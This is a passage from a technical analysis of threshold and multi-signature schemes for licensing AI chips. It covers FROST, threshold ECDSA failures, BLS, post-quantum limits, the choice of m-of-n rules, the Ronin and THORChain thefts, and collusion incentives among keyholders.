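| 2 | 16 | −3 | 9 | 76 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Combined | | | 3 | 100 | 14 |

The chip receives only 100 and 14. It computes 8¹⁴ = 34 and 100 × 72⁴ = 34, and accepts the license because the results match. Nobody had to compute the private key, and the signature doesn't show which three keyholders took part.

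### Why FROST uses two signing nonces

The scheme just described is unsafe if a keyholder takes part in many signing sessions at once, as would probably happen when licensing thousands of chips. FROST, the protocol published by the RFC Editor, defends against forgery attacks that worked on earlier Schnorr-based threshold schemes. In one such attack, keyholders 2 and 3 are dishonest and keyholder 1 is honest. The symbol u stands for keyholder 1's weighted share, w₁ × s₁.

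1. The attackers open 256 sessions with keyholder 1, each for a harmless license. In session j, keyholder 1 announces a value Rⱼ.
2. For each session, the attackers prepare two possible R values of their own. One would lead to the challenge aⱼ and the other to bⱼ. They don't choose yet.
3. They compute a multiplier qⱼ = 2ʲ⁻¹ / (bⱼ − aⱼ) for each session. They raise each Rⱼ to the power qⱼ and multiply the results together to get R′.
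4. They hash R′ with the public key and the license they want to forge, which gives the challenge c′.
5. They subtract the sum of all the qⱼaⱼ from c′ and write the result in binary, which takes at most 256 digits. Where digit j, counted from the right, is 1, they choose bⱼ for that session, and otherwise aⱼ. The chosen challenges cⱼ, each multiplied by its qⱼ, now add up to c′.
6. Keyholder 1 answers each session with rⱼ + cⱼ × u. The attackers multiply each answer by qⱼ and add them up.

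The r terms in that sum belong to R′, and the rest is c′ × u, so the attackers have keyholder 1's part of a signature on a license it never saw. They add their own parts to complete the forgery. The attack takes a few hundred hashes and some arithmetic.

In FROST, each signer has two signing nonces, d and e, and announces 8ᵈ and 8ᵉ. It then hashes the public key, the license, everyone's announced values and its own number to get a binding factor f. The signer uses d + f × e in place of r:

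zᵢ = dᵢ + fᵢ × eᵢ + c × wᵢ × sᵢ.

If the attackers switch from one of their prepared values to the other, f changes, and so does keyholder 1's contribution to R. The attack requires them to fix R′ in step 3, before they choose in step 5. But every choice now changes R′, and therefore c′, so they can't fix R′ in advance and the attack fails.

Multiplying a single nonce by a binding factor would not stop the attack. Keyholder 1's answer would be f × r + c × u, and the attackers could divide it by f, which they know, to get r + (c/f) × u. They could then run the same attack with c/f as the challenge.

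### What FROST requires of the keyholders

A signer must never use the same signing nonce twice. Suppose keyholder 1 in the simpler scheme uses r₁ = 5 to answer the challenge 4 with 15, then uses it again to answer the challenge 9 with 2. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives 13, which equals (4 − 9) times the keyholder's weighted share, modulo 17. Dividing by (4 − 9) gives a weighted share of 11, and removing the weight gives a share of 15. Two other dishonest keyholders could then combine this share with their own to recover the whole key.

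This could happen by accident if a keyholder restored its signing computer from a backup that still held a nonce it had since used. The RFC Editor's protocol therefore requires signers to delete nonces after use. It also forbids computing nonces from the license and the key, as a single Ed25519 signer does. If signers did this, a dishonest participant could repeat a session with different values of its own and get two answers that use the same nonce.

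FROST needs two rounds of messages. A coordinator collects the announced values, sends the full list and the license to the signers, and adds up their answers. The coordinator handles no secrets, and the messages can be public if the signers can tell who sent them. But the coordinator chooses what the group signs, so each signer has to check the license before answering.

If one of the chosen signers drops out after the first round, the others have to start again with new nonces. If each of three signers had a 5% chance of dropping out, about 14% of sessions would fail. A keyholder can also block a signature by sending a wrong answer, but the coordinator can identify the sender by checking each answer separately. The RFC Editor mentions a wrapper protocol called ROAST that lets signing finish despite such behavior.

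### Why ECDSA is harder to share

The security blocks that Petrie designed check ECDSA signatures, which FROST doesn't produce. One version of FROST uses P-256, a curve that ECDSA also uses, but it produces Schnorr signatures, which an ECDSA checker would reject.

An ECDSA signer picks a secret random number k, derives a public number t from it, and computes

z = (h + t × s) / k,

where h is the hash of the license and s the private key. If the signers hold random numbers that add up to k, they can't each divide by their own part. Modulo 17, the parts 3 and 5 add up to 8. Their inverses, 6 and 7, add up to 13, but the inverse of 8 is 15.

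The signers can get around this with another random secret, v, which they also hold in parts. They reveal only the product k × v, which shows nothing about k because v is random. They can then replace 1/k with v / (k × v). With k = 8 and v = 5, the product is 40, or 6 modulo 17, and 5/6 is 15, which is also 1/8 modulo 17. This replaces the division by k with multiplication, but the signers now have to compute k × v and v × s without anyone learning k, v or s.

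Multiplying two numbers that are each split among three signers gives nine terms, and six of them, such as k₁ × v₂, combine secrets of different signers. The signers use multi-party computation to calculate these six without revealing their secrets. In a common method, signer 1 encrypts k₁ with Paillier encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Signer 2 multiplies the encrypted number by v₂, subtracts a random number and returns the result, which signer 1 decrypts. The decrypted number and signer 2's random number add up to k₁ × v₂, and neither signer has learned the other's secret.

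This holds only if both signers follow the instructions. A dishonest signer could send a malformed encryption key or an oversized number and learn something from the other signer's response. Each message therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof that it is well formed. Ordinary testing won't reveal a missing proof, because the program still produces valid signatures without it.

### Stolen keys in deployed software

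Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2023), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, showed that a single corrupted party could extract the whole private key during signing. They demonstrated four attacks on protocols and programs for protecting cryptocurrency. The attacks needed 10⁶, 256, 16 and 1 signatures, according to the abstract of their talk at a 2023 NIST workshop.

For chip licenses, how much those numbers matter depends on how often the keyholders sign. If they sign one fleet-wide license a week, an attack that needs 256 signatures takes almost five years. If they license a million chips individually every week, the same attack takes about two and a half minutes, and an attack that needs a million signatures takes a week.

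The researchers work for Fireblocks, which sells such wallets. Fireblocks said it had found the flaws in software from more than 15 wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects. It traced some to a missing zero-knowledge proof in GG18 and GG20, two threshold ECDSA protocols by Gennaro and Goldfeder, and others to wallet makers who had departed from a published two-party protocol. Verichains, a security firm, claimed that nearly all implementations of threshold ECDSA were vulnerable, even after several audits. Both firms have a commercial interest in such findings, but later events support the general point.

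On May 15, 2026, one participant in THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, stole from a vault protected by GG20. Peterson (2026) puts the loss at roughly $10.7 million across at least nine blockchains and notes that the network had more than 100 nodes. THORChain's review describes an attack on threshold signing that combined three individually minor flaws, all in the code since the network adopted GG20. Chains that used a different signature scheme, including Solana, were not exposed. The audit firm QuillAudits blames a library that lacked three years of security fixes, but THORChain's review doesn't confirm this.

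The theft at least became visible quickly, because an automatic checker monitored THORChain's vault balances and the stolen coins moved on public ledgers. But someone who extracted a licensing key could sign licenses and load them into chips in a closed building, where no ledger would record it.

These failures do not rule out a safe implementation of threshold ECDSA. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org*, which introduces a catalog of recurring mistakes in such software, attributes the THORChain theft to a flawed implementation and warns that programmers can introduce errors even when the scheme is sound. But the failures undermine the reason for using the scheme, because an m-of-n rule should withstand m − 1 dishonest keyholders, and here one was enough to defeat it.

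### BLS signatures

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, are easier to split among keyholders than Schnorr or ECDSA signatures. The signer converts the license into a point H on an elliptic curve and multiplies it by the private key s to get the signature, s × H. There is no signing nonce. Keyholder i computes sᵢ × H, and anyone can multiply these parts by the usual weights and add them to get s × H. Each keyholder sends one message and doesn't need to coordinate with the others.

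The chip checks the signature with a pairing, an operation that tests whether two pairs of points differ by the same factor without revealing the factor. The signature is valid if it differs from H by the same factor as the public key differs from a fixed starting point. A pairing takes considerably more computation than an ECDSA check, which matters if each of 10,000 security blocks has to do it. BLS already works in practice outside AI, in the drand network, whose public random numbers are threshold BLS signatures. NIST hasn't standardized BLS.

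### Quantum computers and the state of NIST's project

Quantum computers threaten Schnorr and BLS signatures as well as ECDSA, and splitting the key doesn't protect against them. A list of separate signatures is easy to adapt, because each keyholder can switch to a post-quantum algorithm independently, provided the chip can verify the new signatures. Threshold versions of those algorithms are much less developed.

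ML-DSA is NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Like a Schnorr signature, an ML-DSA signature adds a random number to a challenge times the key, but it is secure only if the numbers stay small. The signer must discard any result that is too large and try again, because publishing it would leak information about the key. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, one signer needs about four attempts on average. If three signers each had to pass a similar test in the same attempt, they would need about 4³ = 64. The weights from secret sharing also make the numbers too large, because fractions become large numbers in modular arithmetic. One approach is to design shares that stay small. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* lists Mithril, a scheme of this kind, among the proposals presented in January 2026.

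Hash-based signatures are also standardized, but computing one involves no sum that keyholders could split among themselves. The signers would have to compute parts of the hash function jointly using multi-party computation, or have a dealer prepare material in advance.

The NIST project collected 60 short proposals in three rounds during 2026, with 26 in January, 10 in July and 24 in the autumn. At least seven deal with ECDSA, and roughly a third with post-quantum signatures. Three are for ML-DSA, and the teams behind two of those reported patents or patent applications that may apply. Other post-quantum proposals cover hash-based signatures and FALCON, which NIST is still turning into a standard.

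The proposals are previews, and each team still has to submit a full package with a specification, open-source code and test results. By late November, NIST hadn't set the deadlines. Its call for submissions requires threshold signatures to pass the same check as ordinary ones, so chips would not need a special verifier. But NIST describes the outcome as reference material for later recommendations, and its August 2022 notes on threshold Schnorr signatures are still a draft. A chip designer who wants an official standard for threshold signing, post-quantum or not, will probably have to wait years.

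### What each method needs on the chip

A threshold ECDSA signature would leave Petrie's security block unchanged, because the keyholders apply the m-of-n rule among themselves. A threshold Schnorr signature needs a different check of similar size. It also needs a hash circuit, which Petrie's estimate doesn't include, although standard ECDSA also hashes the license.

To check a list of signatures under a 3-of-5 rule, every block needs all five public keys, the number 3, and logic that counts different signers. The four extra keys total 1,056 bits and, at about one transistor per bit, would add less than 3% to a block of 40,000 transistors. The same circuit can check the three signatures in turn, so a renewal takes three times as long. A bigger problem than the size of the keys is that the wiring would fix the five keyholders for the life of the chip.

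Post-quantum keys make a list larger. An ML-DSA public key takes at least 1,312 bytes, so five of them take 52,480 bits, more than the number of transistors in Petrie's whole block. The block could instead store a 32-byte hash of the list and receive the keys with each license, but this would require sending more data each time.

Petrie mentions hardwired "public key(s)" but doesn't work out how different blocks might use different keys. The scheme described here is an inference from how the blocks operate, and nobody seems to have proposed it for AI chips. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and five keyholders, and the factory hardwires each keyholder's public key into 2,000 blocks. Each block needs only one key and one check. If any keyholder refuses to sign, 2,000 blocks stay off, and the chip computes correctly only if all its blocks work. The scheme can therefore enforce a 5-of-5 rule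 but not a 3-of-5 rule.

The factory could get 3-of-5 by copying the cabinet with many locks. It would make ten kinds of block, one for each pair of keyholders, and each kind would accept a signature from any one of the three keyholders outside its pair. Any three keyholders could then unlock every kind, but no two could unlock the kind that excludes them both. However, a thief with two stolen keys could unlock 9,000 of the 10,000 blocks and would have to defeat only the other 1,000 physically. With a list or a threshold signature, two stolen keys or shares wouldn't unlock any blocks.

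A guarantee processor avoids most of these constraints because an update can change its list of signers, as in Petrie and Aarne's design.

| | List of m signatures | Threshold signature | Reconstructed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a complete key exists | With each keyholder, but it counts as only one approval | Nowhere, if the keyholders generated it jointly | In one machine each time the group signs |
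| Data on the chip | n public keys and the number m | One public key | One public key |
| Circuitry on the chip | m checks and a count of different signers | One ordinary check | One ordinary check |
| Can others identify the signers? | Yes, from the license | Not from the signature, though session records may show them | Not from the signature |
| Changing keyholders | The list on the chip has to change | New shares for the same public key; the old shares have to be destroyed | The same, but anyone who copied the rebuilt key can still sign |
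| Signing rounds | One, with no contact between keyholders | Two in FROST, one with BLS, usually more with ECDSA | One, in which each keyholder sends its share |
| Maturity | Uses standard signatures | FROST has a published specification but isn't a standard; threshold ECDSA is in commercial use and has had serious flaws; post-quantum versions are proposals | Uses secret sharing from 1979 and standard signatures |

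For a guarantee processor, a list looks like the better choice. It adds little overhead there, it works with post-quantum signatures now, and a flaw in one keyholder's software exposes only one approval, not the whole key. The case for threshold signatures is stronger with security blocks, where a fixed list would prevent any change of keyholders. A designer who wanted them could avoid threshold ECDSA by having the blocks check Ed25519 signatures, which follow a Schnorr-type standard and can be produced with FROST.

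## Choosing how many keyholders must sign

The signature methods allow different choices of m and n. The right choice depends on three things that can go wrong with the keyholders. Theft means that an outsider can sign with a keyholder's key. Collusion means that keyholders deliberately use their own keys together to approve something the rule was meant to prevent. Absence means that a signature doesn't arrive, whether because the keyholder's office burned down or because the keyholder refused the request.

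The chip only counts valid signatures, so it can't distinguish between key theft, collusion among keyholders, and a keyholder's absence. The risk of theft or collusion is a reason to raise m, the number of signatures required, and the risk of absence is a reason to lower it.

### The smallest numbers that work

Suppose that up to t keyholders are bad, meaning that they collude or that someone has stolen their keys. Between them they can put t signatures on any license, so the chip has to demand at least one more:

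m ≥ t + 1.

Now suppose that u of the others may be missing when a legitimate license is due. The n − u keyholders who remain must be able to reach m, so

n ≥ m + u ≥ t + u + 1.

To withstand two bad keyholders and two missing ones, a scheme therefore needs m = 3 and n = 5.

The second condition assumes that the bad keyholders still sign legitimate licenses. This is plausible if a thief copied a key and left the original in place, or if a colluder wants to look normal. But a saboteur would refuse to sign, so n − t − u has to be at least m, which gives n ≥ 2t + u + 1. Tolerating two saboteurs and two absentees therefore requires at least seven keyholders. A 3-of-5 rule can still issue licenses with two saboteurs, or with one saboteur and one absentee, but not with two saboteurs and an absentee.

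A third condition applies if two groups with no members in common must not both be able to authorize. Under a 2-of-5 rule, one pair could sign a rule update while another pair signed a contradictory one. Any two groups of m keyholders share at least 2m − n members, so if 2m > n, at least one keyholder would have to sign both updates. *TEE-BFT* (2025), an economic model of data-center providers who can jointly trigger an event such as a decryption, uses the smallest m that satisfies this condition, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1. It notes that designers often prefer a simple majority because it keeps the system running.

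If two groups of signers share only one member, that member must be honest to prevent the groups from approving conflicting versions. If t keyholders might sign both versions, the overlap must be larger than t, so 2m must be at least n + t + 1. With five keyholders, one of whom might sign both, m rises to 4. Licenses for different chips don't conflict, so this matters mainly for rule updates.

### The odds when keyholders fail independently

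Those conditions show which failures a rule survives, but not how likely the fatal ones are. In the simplest model, someone compromises each keyholder with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least m of the n are compromised is then a binomial sum:

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keyholders out of n. The chance that too few are present is the same sum with the probability of absence in place of p, starting at the size of the blocking set, n − m + 1.

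Suppose each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being absent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The chance that at least three are compromised, which is enough to sign, is 0.116%.

| Rule | Unauthorized approval possible | Legitimate approval blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
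| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The best row depends on how much more harmful an unauthorized approval is than a blocked approval. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 lowers the risk of an unauthorized approval by 0.113 percentage points and raises the risk of a blocked one by 2.14 points, so it is worthwhile if an unauthorized approval is more than 19 times as harmful. Going from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5 is worthwhile only if the ratio is above about 6,900. A ratio above 19 is easy to believe for a license that covers a dangerous training run, but it may not be for routine work.

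The risks in the two columns also build up differently over time. If the keyholders sign weekly for five years, and absences in different weeks are independent, a 3-of-5 rule has a 26% chance of missing at least one week. A 4-of-5 rule would miss about six weeks and a 5-of-5 rule about 59. A missed week does little harm if the chips have a spare license, but a stolen key remains a risk until it is replaced. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of being compromised each year and nobody replaces the keys, that chance grows to 23% over five years, and the chance that at least three of the five are compromised grows from 0.12% to 8%.

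Having more keyholders helps prevent both unauthorized licenses and the blocking of legitimate ones. A 5-of-9 rule has a 0.003% chance of each error. It is about as hard to defeat by stealing keys as a 4-of-5 rule, and it blocks legitimate licenses almost 700 times less often.

The 5% figures are illustrations. Even for cryptocurrency wallets, where keys have been going missing for years, Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, found no good measurements of how often it happens. His model gives each key four possible states: safe, lost, leaked (both the owner and a thief have it) or stolen (only the thief has it). A stolen key both brings the thief closer to m and takes the owner further away. With three keys and a 5% chance of theft each, a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.73% of the time. Adding a fourth key with an equal vote raises the failure rate to 1.4%, because two thefts are still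 enough to cause a failure under either 2-of-4 or 3-of-4.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for a formula for the best threshold. They treat the threshold as a fraction τ = m/n. The owner can reach it with probability 1 − aτ²/2 and an attacker with probability 1 − bτ²/2, where a and b measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts each of them out. Minimizing the expected loss gives

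τ = √(1/a − 1/b).

With the values Ray and Saraswathi plot, a = 1 and b = 2.5, the best fraction is 0.77, close to a 4-of-5 rule. They conclude that better-protected keys justify a higher threshold. The binomial model implies the opposite. If the chance of compromise is 5%, moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 is worthwhile only when an unauthorized approval is at least about 19 times as harmful as a blocked one. If the chance falls to 1%, that ratio rises to about 2,200. The models disagree because Ray and Saraswathi represent better protection as a larger b, which makes each extra signature a bigger obstacle to the attacker. In the binomial model, better protection has already removed most of the risk that an extra signature would guard against.

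Their formula also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule, a simplification they acknowledge. At 5% per keyholder, the chance of an unauthorized approval is 0.73% for 2-of-3 and 0.009% for 4-of-6. They also find that the threshold should usually fall as time passes and owners lose keys, but this doesn't carry over well to chips. If a 3-of-5 rule relaxed to 2-of-5 after a long deadlock, two keyholders could approve a run that the other three opposed just by waiting.

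### When one event takes several keys

Everything in the table depends on independence. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that compromises every keyholder at once, such as a flaw in signing software they all use. The 3-of-5 risk becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 1.1%,

nearly ten times what it was. A 5-of-9 rule does hardly better, at 1.003%, and no choice of m or n brings the risk below 1%. Once a common cause dominates, money is better spent on making the keyholders different from each other, with different software, hardware and governments, than on adding more of them.

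If the same administrator runs two of the five keys in a 3-of-5 scheme, a single break-in exposes both. The risk of unauthorized approval then rises from 0.12% to 0.73%, exactly the same as under a 2-of-3 rule with independent keyholders.

The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 shows how links between keyholders form. Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity, and its bridge let players move cryptocurrency to and from Ethereum. Nine validator computers each held a signing key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) and Fortune (2022), Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine validators, and a fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organization connected with the game.

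The attacker needed to break into only one company. Ronin's *Back to Building*, its later account, describes the sequence:

1. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked the Axie DAO for help. The DAO put Sky Mavis on a list of parties allowed to sign various transactions on its behalf.
2. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed Sky Mavis from the list.
3. The attacker compromised a Sky Mavis employee through targeted phishing and used that access to reach the company's four validators.
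4. Through a Sky Mavis server that handled free transactions, the attacker also obtained the DAO validator's signature.
5. On March 23, two forged withdrawals took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

Nobody noticed until March 29, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. Ronin lists five hacked private keys, but its description of the server suggests that the attacker could get the fifth validator, the DAO's, to sign without ever having its key. Either way, the attacker had the five signatures that a 5-of-9 rule requires.

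If each of nine independent validators had a 5% chance of compromise, the rule would have had a 0.003% chance of failing. In practice, a 5% chance of a break-in at Sky Mavis meant a 5% chance of losing everything, a risk about 1,500 times as high. Removing the old permission would have cut this only to about 1.1%, because the attacker would also have had to compromise one of the five outside validators.

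Ronin had required only five signatures because some validators lagged behind the others or got stuck. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight of nine, which would have stopped this attacker. But any two validators could then halt the bridge, and Sky Mavis alone ran four. Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to expand to 21 within three months. More validators help only if their operators are separate, and the March 2022 theft depended on how many validators Sky Mavis could sign for.

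### Collusion is a decision

Collusion is deliberate, so the binomial formula is the wrong tool for estimating its likelihood. If an offer is good enough for one of three similar keyholders, it is probably good enough for the other two. Eyal leaves this correlation out of his model and lists it as future work, giving the example of two employees who defect together.

*TEE-BFT* treats collusion as a game. Colluding providers can capture a bounty if at least K of them act together, each risks a sanction, and there is a fixed chance of detection per member. When all providers follow the same strategy, the only possible stable outcomes are that everyone colludes or that nobody does. The flavor of the result comes through in a simpler calculation. Let m colluders share a bounty B equally, and let each face a chance q of detection, in which case it gets nothing and pays a sanction F. Collusion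 pays if

(1 − q) × B/m > q × F.

If colluders split a $300 million bounty equally, and each faces a $500 million sanction with a 10% chance of detection, then under a 3-of-5 rule each can expect to gain $90 million and lose $50 million. Raising m to 5 reduces the expected gain to $54 million, which still exceeds the expected loss. Doubling the chance of detection to 20% is a stronger deterrent in this example, because even under the 3-of-5 rule each colluder's expected gain falls to $80 million and the expected loss rises to $100 million.

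Some keyholders can also be bribed for less than others. An outsider will bribe the cheapest m to get a license, or the cheapest n − m + 1 to block one. Suppose the five keyholders would accept $10 million, $20 million, $50 million, $200 million and $1 billion.

| Rule | Cost of buying an approval | Cost of buying a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 4-of-5 | $280 million | $30 million |
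| 5-of-5 | $1,280 million | $10 million |

Buying a refusal may cost less than the table's figures, because a keyholder can always find a respectable reason not to sign. Adding keyholders, as advised earlier, can also make approvals cheaper to buy. If a 3-of-5 scheme grew to 5-of-9 by admitting four poorly funded bodies that could each be bribed for $5 million, the price of an approval would drop from $80 million to $30 million, even though the same change makes the scheme 35 times safer against random theft.

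Bribing a group is difficult in practice because nobody wants to be the first to accept. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) describes a blockchain program that gets around this. Participants commit to the program and leave a deposit large enough that disobeying its instructions would lose them money. The program instructs them to behave honestly unless enough have joined for the collusion to succeed, so joining early carries little risk. Governments are unlikely to sign up to such a program, but an escrow agent could do the same job for them.

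Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe another incentive to sell in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. In existing threshold decryption systems, a group large enough to decrypt can sell a working key that doesn't reveal who sold it, which they call a risk-free profit. A large enough group of keyholders could similarly rebuild a shared licensing key and sell it. If each license instead carried a list of separate signatures, every forged license would at least show whose keys made it.

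Some of these models try to set conspirators against each other. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019), participants put down deposits, and a conspirator can profit by turning the others in. If the deposits are large enough, a conspiracy of many small participants fails. The scheme remains vulnerable to two large participants that have each invested at least half of what a successful conspiracy needs, or to one entity that secretly controls enough participants by itself. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting colluders submit a cryptographic proof against their partners. *STAKE* (2026), which applies the idea to payment networks, distributes the stakes of hostile members among those who betray them. Its simulations also include bribery, where hostile members become better able to win over the rest as their number grows, because fewer members are left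 to bribe.

Deposits and fines suit companies better than states, which may be the keyholders that matter most. In *International Security Applications*, Aarne and Petrie model whether one of two rival blocs would cheat on an AI agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and call the value of winning an AI race W. Cheating restarts the race, which ends in a catastrophe worth 0 with probability d. Otherwise the first to cheat wins with probability v. Cooperation is stable if

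W × (1 − d) × v < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, a bloc should cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. With W = 2, the threshold falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to W, which seems hard to measure for a real government. The model still shows what a state keyholder would weigh before signing a secret license, and none of those factors depends on m.

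### Unequal votes and separate blocs

An m-of-n rule gives every keyholder one vote, but a weighted rule can give some more, as in Shamir's example of a company president who holds extra key shares. Eyal found that a weighted rule can be best even when the keys are equally reliable. With four keys, each with small chances of loss, leakage and theft, the best rule was often to accept either keys 1, 2 and 3 together or key 4 with any one of the others. This gives key 4 two votes and requires three of the five votes, so ties are impossible. If theft is the only danger and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, this rule fails 0.73% of the time, as often as a 2-of-3 rule and less often than a rule with four equal votes.

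Mouallem and Eyal (2023) proved in *Asynchronous Authentication* that whenever two rules differ, and neither always accepts nor always refuses, each succeeds in some situations where the other fails. The best rule therefore depends on how likely those situations are. They also found that adding a few credentials that are easy to lose but hard to steal can cut a wallet's failure rate by orders of magnitude.

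Results like these need care when institutions hold the keys. Eyal describes two keys that each have a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of leaking, and a third that has a 10% chance of loss but never leaks. The best rule accepts either the third key alone or the other two together. That is sensible for one person's wallet, but for chip licenses it would let one institution approve anything by itself because its key can't be stolen. The rule doesn't account for how the institution itself might use the key.

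Grouped rules address collusion within a bloc. If two rival blocs have three keyholders each, a 4-of-6 rule lets one bloc approve a license with a single defector from the other. A grouped rule requires two signatures from each bloc. The table compares the two rules, again assuming a 5% chance of compromise and a 5% chance of absence.

| | 4-of-6 | Two of three from each bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized approval, all keyholders independent | 0.009% | 0.005% |
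| Legitimate approval blocked | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Unauthorized approval once one bloc's three keyholders collude | 14% | 0.7% |

The grouped rule blocks legitimate licenses about six times as often, because two absences in the same bloc are enough to stop one. In exchange, a bloc that controls all its own keyholders still needs two signatures from the other bloc.

No assignment of votes with a single threshold can reproduce the grouped rule. With keyholders A1 to A3 in one bloc and B1 to B3 in the other, the groups {A1, A2, B1, B2} and {A2, A3, B2, B3} must pass, while {A1, A2, A3, B2} and {A2, B1, B2, B3} must fail. Each keyholder appears as often in the two passing groups as in the two failing ones, so both pairs have the same total votes. If both passing groups met the threshold, at least one failing group would meet it too. The chip therefore has to count each bloc separately or check two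 threshold signatures.

### Who can stop the chips

A government will probably look first at the blocking set, since it shows who could switch off its data centers. With weighted votes, the members of a blocking set must together hold at least N − K + 1 votes, where N is the total and K the number required. Aarne and Petrie say a major state needs n − k votes to block, in their notation, which is one too few. With five votes and three required, a state holding two can refuse, but the other three votes still pass the measure.

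If a chip accepts a license signed by any one of n major states, the rule is 1-of-n, and a license is blocked only if all n states refuse to sign. This protects owners very well against a hostile government but leaves everyone else poorly protected against a careless or dishonest one. If each of five states has an independent 5% risk of compromise, there is a 23% chance that somebody can issue unauthorized licenses.

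In *International Security Applications*, the basic arrangement for changing the rules that chips enforce is n-of-n, so every approver must sign. This has the same purpose as letting any one approver grant a license. A new rule usually forbids something, so in both cases a restriction needs everyone's agreement. Aarne and Petrie recognize the drawback that the approver most tolerant of risk determines how strict the rules can be. The more approvers there are, the more tolerant that approver is likely to be. They suggest that smaller states could share one seat. For example, ten states might control a single approver's key under their own 6-of-10 rule, which would let any five of them withhold that approver's signature.

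The alternative is a majority or supermajority vote, with more votes for some states and perhaps a few for large companies. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise combine against them. A state that couldn't predict which side it would be on might still accept voting without vetoes, as a check on any one country gaining too much power.

Because the rules expire, an approver that had secretly found a way to free its own chips from them could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign an update. Aarne and Petrie's fallback, which lets a smaller group extend the current rules, guards against this, but choosing the size of that group involves the same trade-off, shown here for three approvers.

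| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Approvers who could extend them secretly | Approvers who could force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The middle column matters because one approver can cheat if an extension needs only one signature. All three approvers could sign a stricter update while one of them secretly signs an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centers, where the chips cannot detect that the update exists. Requiring two signatures for an extension prevents one approver from doing this alone, but it also lets two approvers threaten a lockdown to extract concessions from the third.

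Aarne and Petrie consider two technical remedies. Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, though a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Or each approver's private key could sit inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. They leave the details of the second remedy to further research.

A lockdown would also be less harmful if expired chips fell back on restrictive baseline rules that still allowed small-scale computing. An outvoted state could then decline an update and keep its ordinary services running, which would make a k-of-n rule easier to accept. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and expect baseline rules to be very hard to implement in early hardware.

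## Secret collusion among keyholders

A higher threshold requires more keyholders to collude, but the others may still never find out. If five keyholders hold shares of one key under a 3-of-5 rule, any three can meet once and rebuild it, and anyone who keeps a copy can then sign licenses alone. The other two notice nothing, because their shares still work. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that even the dealer who handed out the shares can't tell that a group has pooled them, let alone prove it, without access to the group's private communications.

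Colluding keyholders can run the normal threshold signing protocol among themselves on a license that nobody else has seen, without rebuilding the key. Careful conspirators might prefer this because a rebuilt key would let each of them sign licenses without the others knowing. If they use the protocol instead, their shares stay secret and they need each other again to sign the next license.

### Where a secret license would show up

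Unlike the coins stolen from THORChain, a secret license doesn't have to appear in any public record. In a disconnected data center, the conspirators and their customer may be the only people who handle the license file. Signed usage reports from the chip would help expose the license only if the chip's owner passed them on, which the owner of a chip reported as lost would not do.

If inspectors find a secret license with a list of separate signatures, they can see whose keys signed it. An ordinary threshold signature under a 3-of-5 rule could have come from any of the ten groups of three keyholders. Ruling out one keyholder leaves four possible groups, and ruling out two leaves one, provided that nobody stole the key. Even with a list, each signer can claim that a thief used its key, but three simultaneous thefts from separate organizations would be hard to believe unless all three used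 the same flawed software.

### Signatures that can be traced

Keyholders may not want every chip owner to see how they voted. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) introduces a signature that hides the signers from the public but lets anyone with a secret tracing key identify them.

1. Each of the m signers signs the license with its own key, which produces an ordinary list of signatures.
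2. A combiner, the party that assembles the final signature, encrypts the list so that only the tracing key can open it.
3. The combiner attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted data contains a valid list for this license, and signs the whole package.
4. The chip checks the proof and the combiner's signature without seeing the list.
5. If someone later questions the license, the tracer decrypts the list and reads off the signers.

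Boneh and Komlo's scheme puts the evidence of who signed inside the signature. If the combiner kept a separate record instead, they explain, a dishonest group could recruit the combiner or delete the entry. They prove that dishonest keyholders can't make a valid license that is untraceable or that incriminates someone who didn't sign it, even with the combiner's and the tracer's secret keys. This also removes the danger that conspirators will pool their keys to rebuild an anonymous key, because their licenses can still be traced to them.

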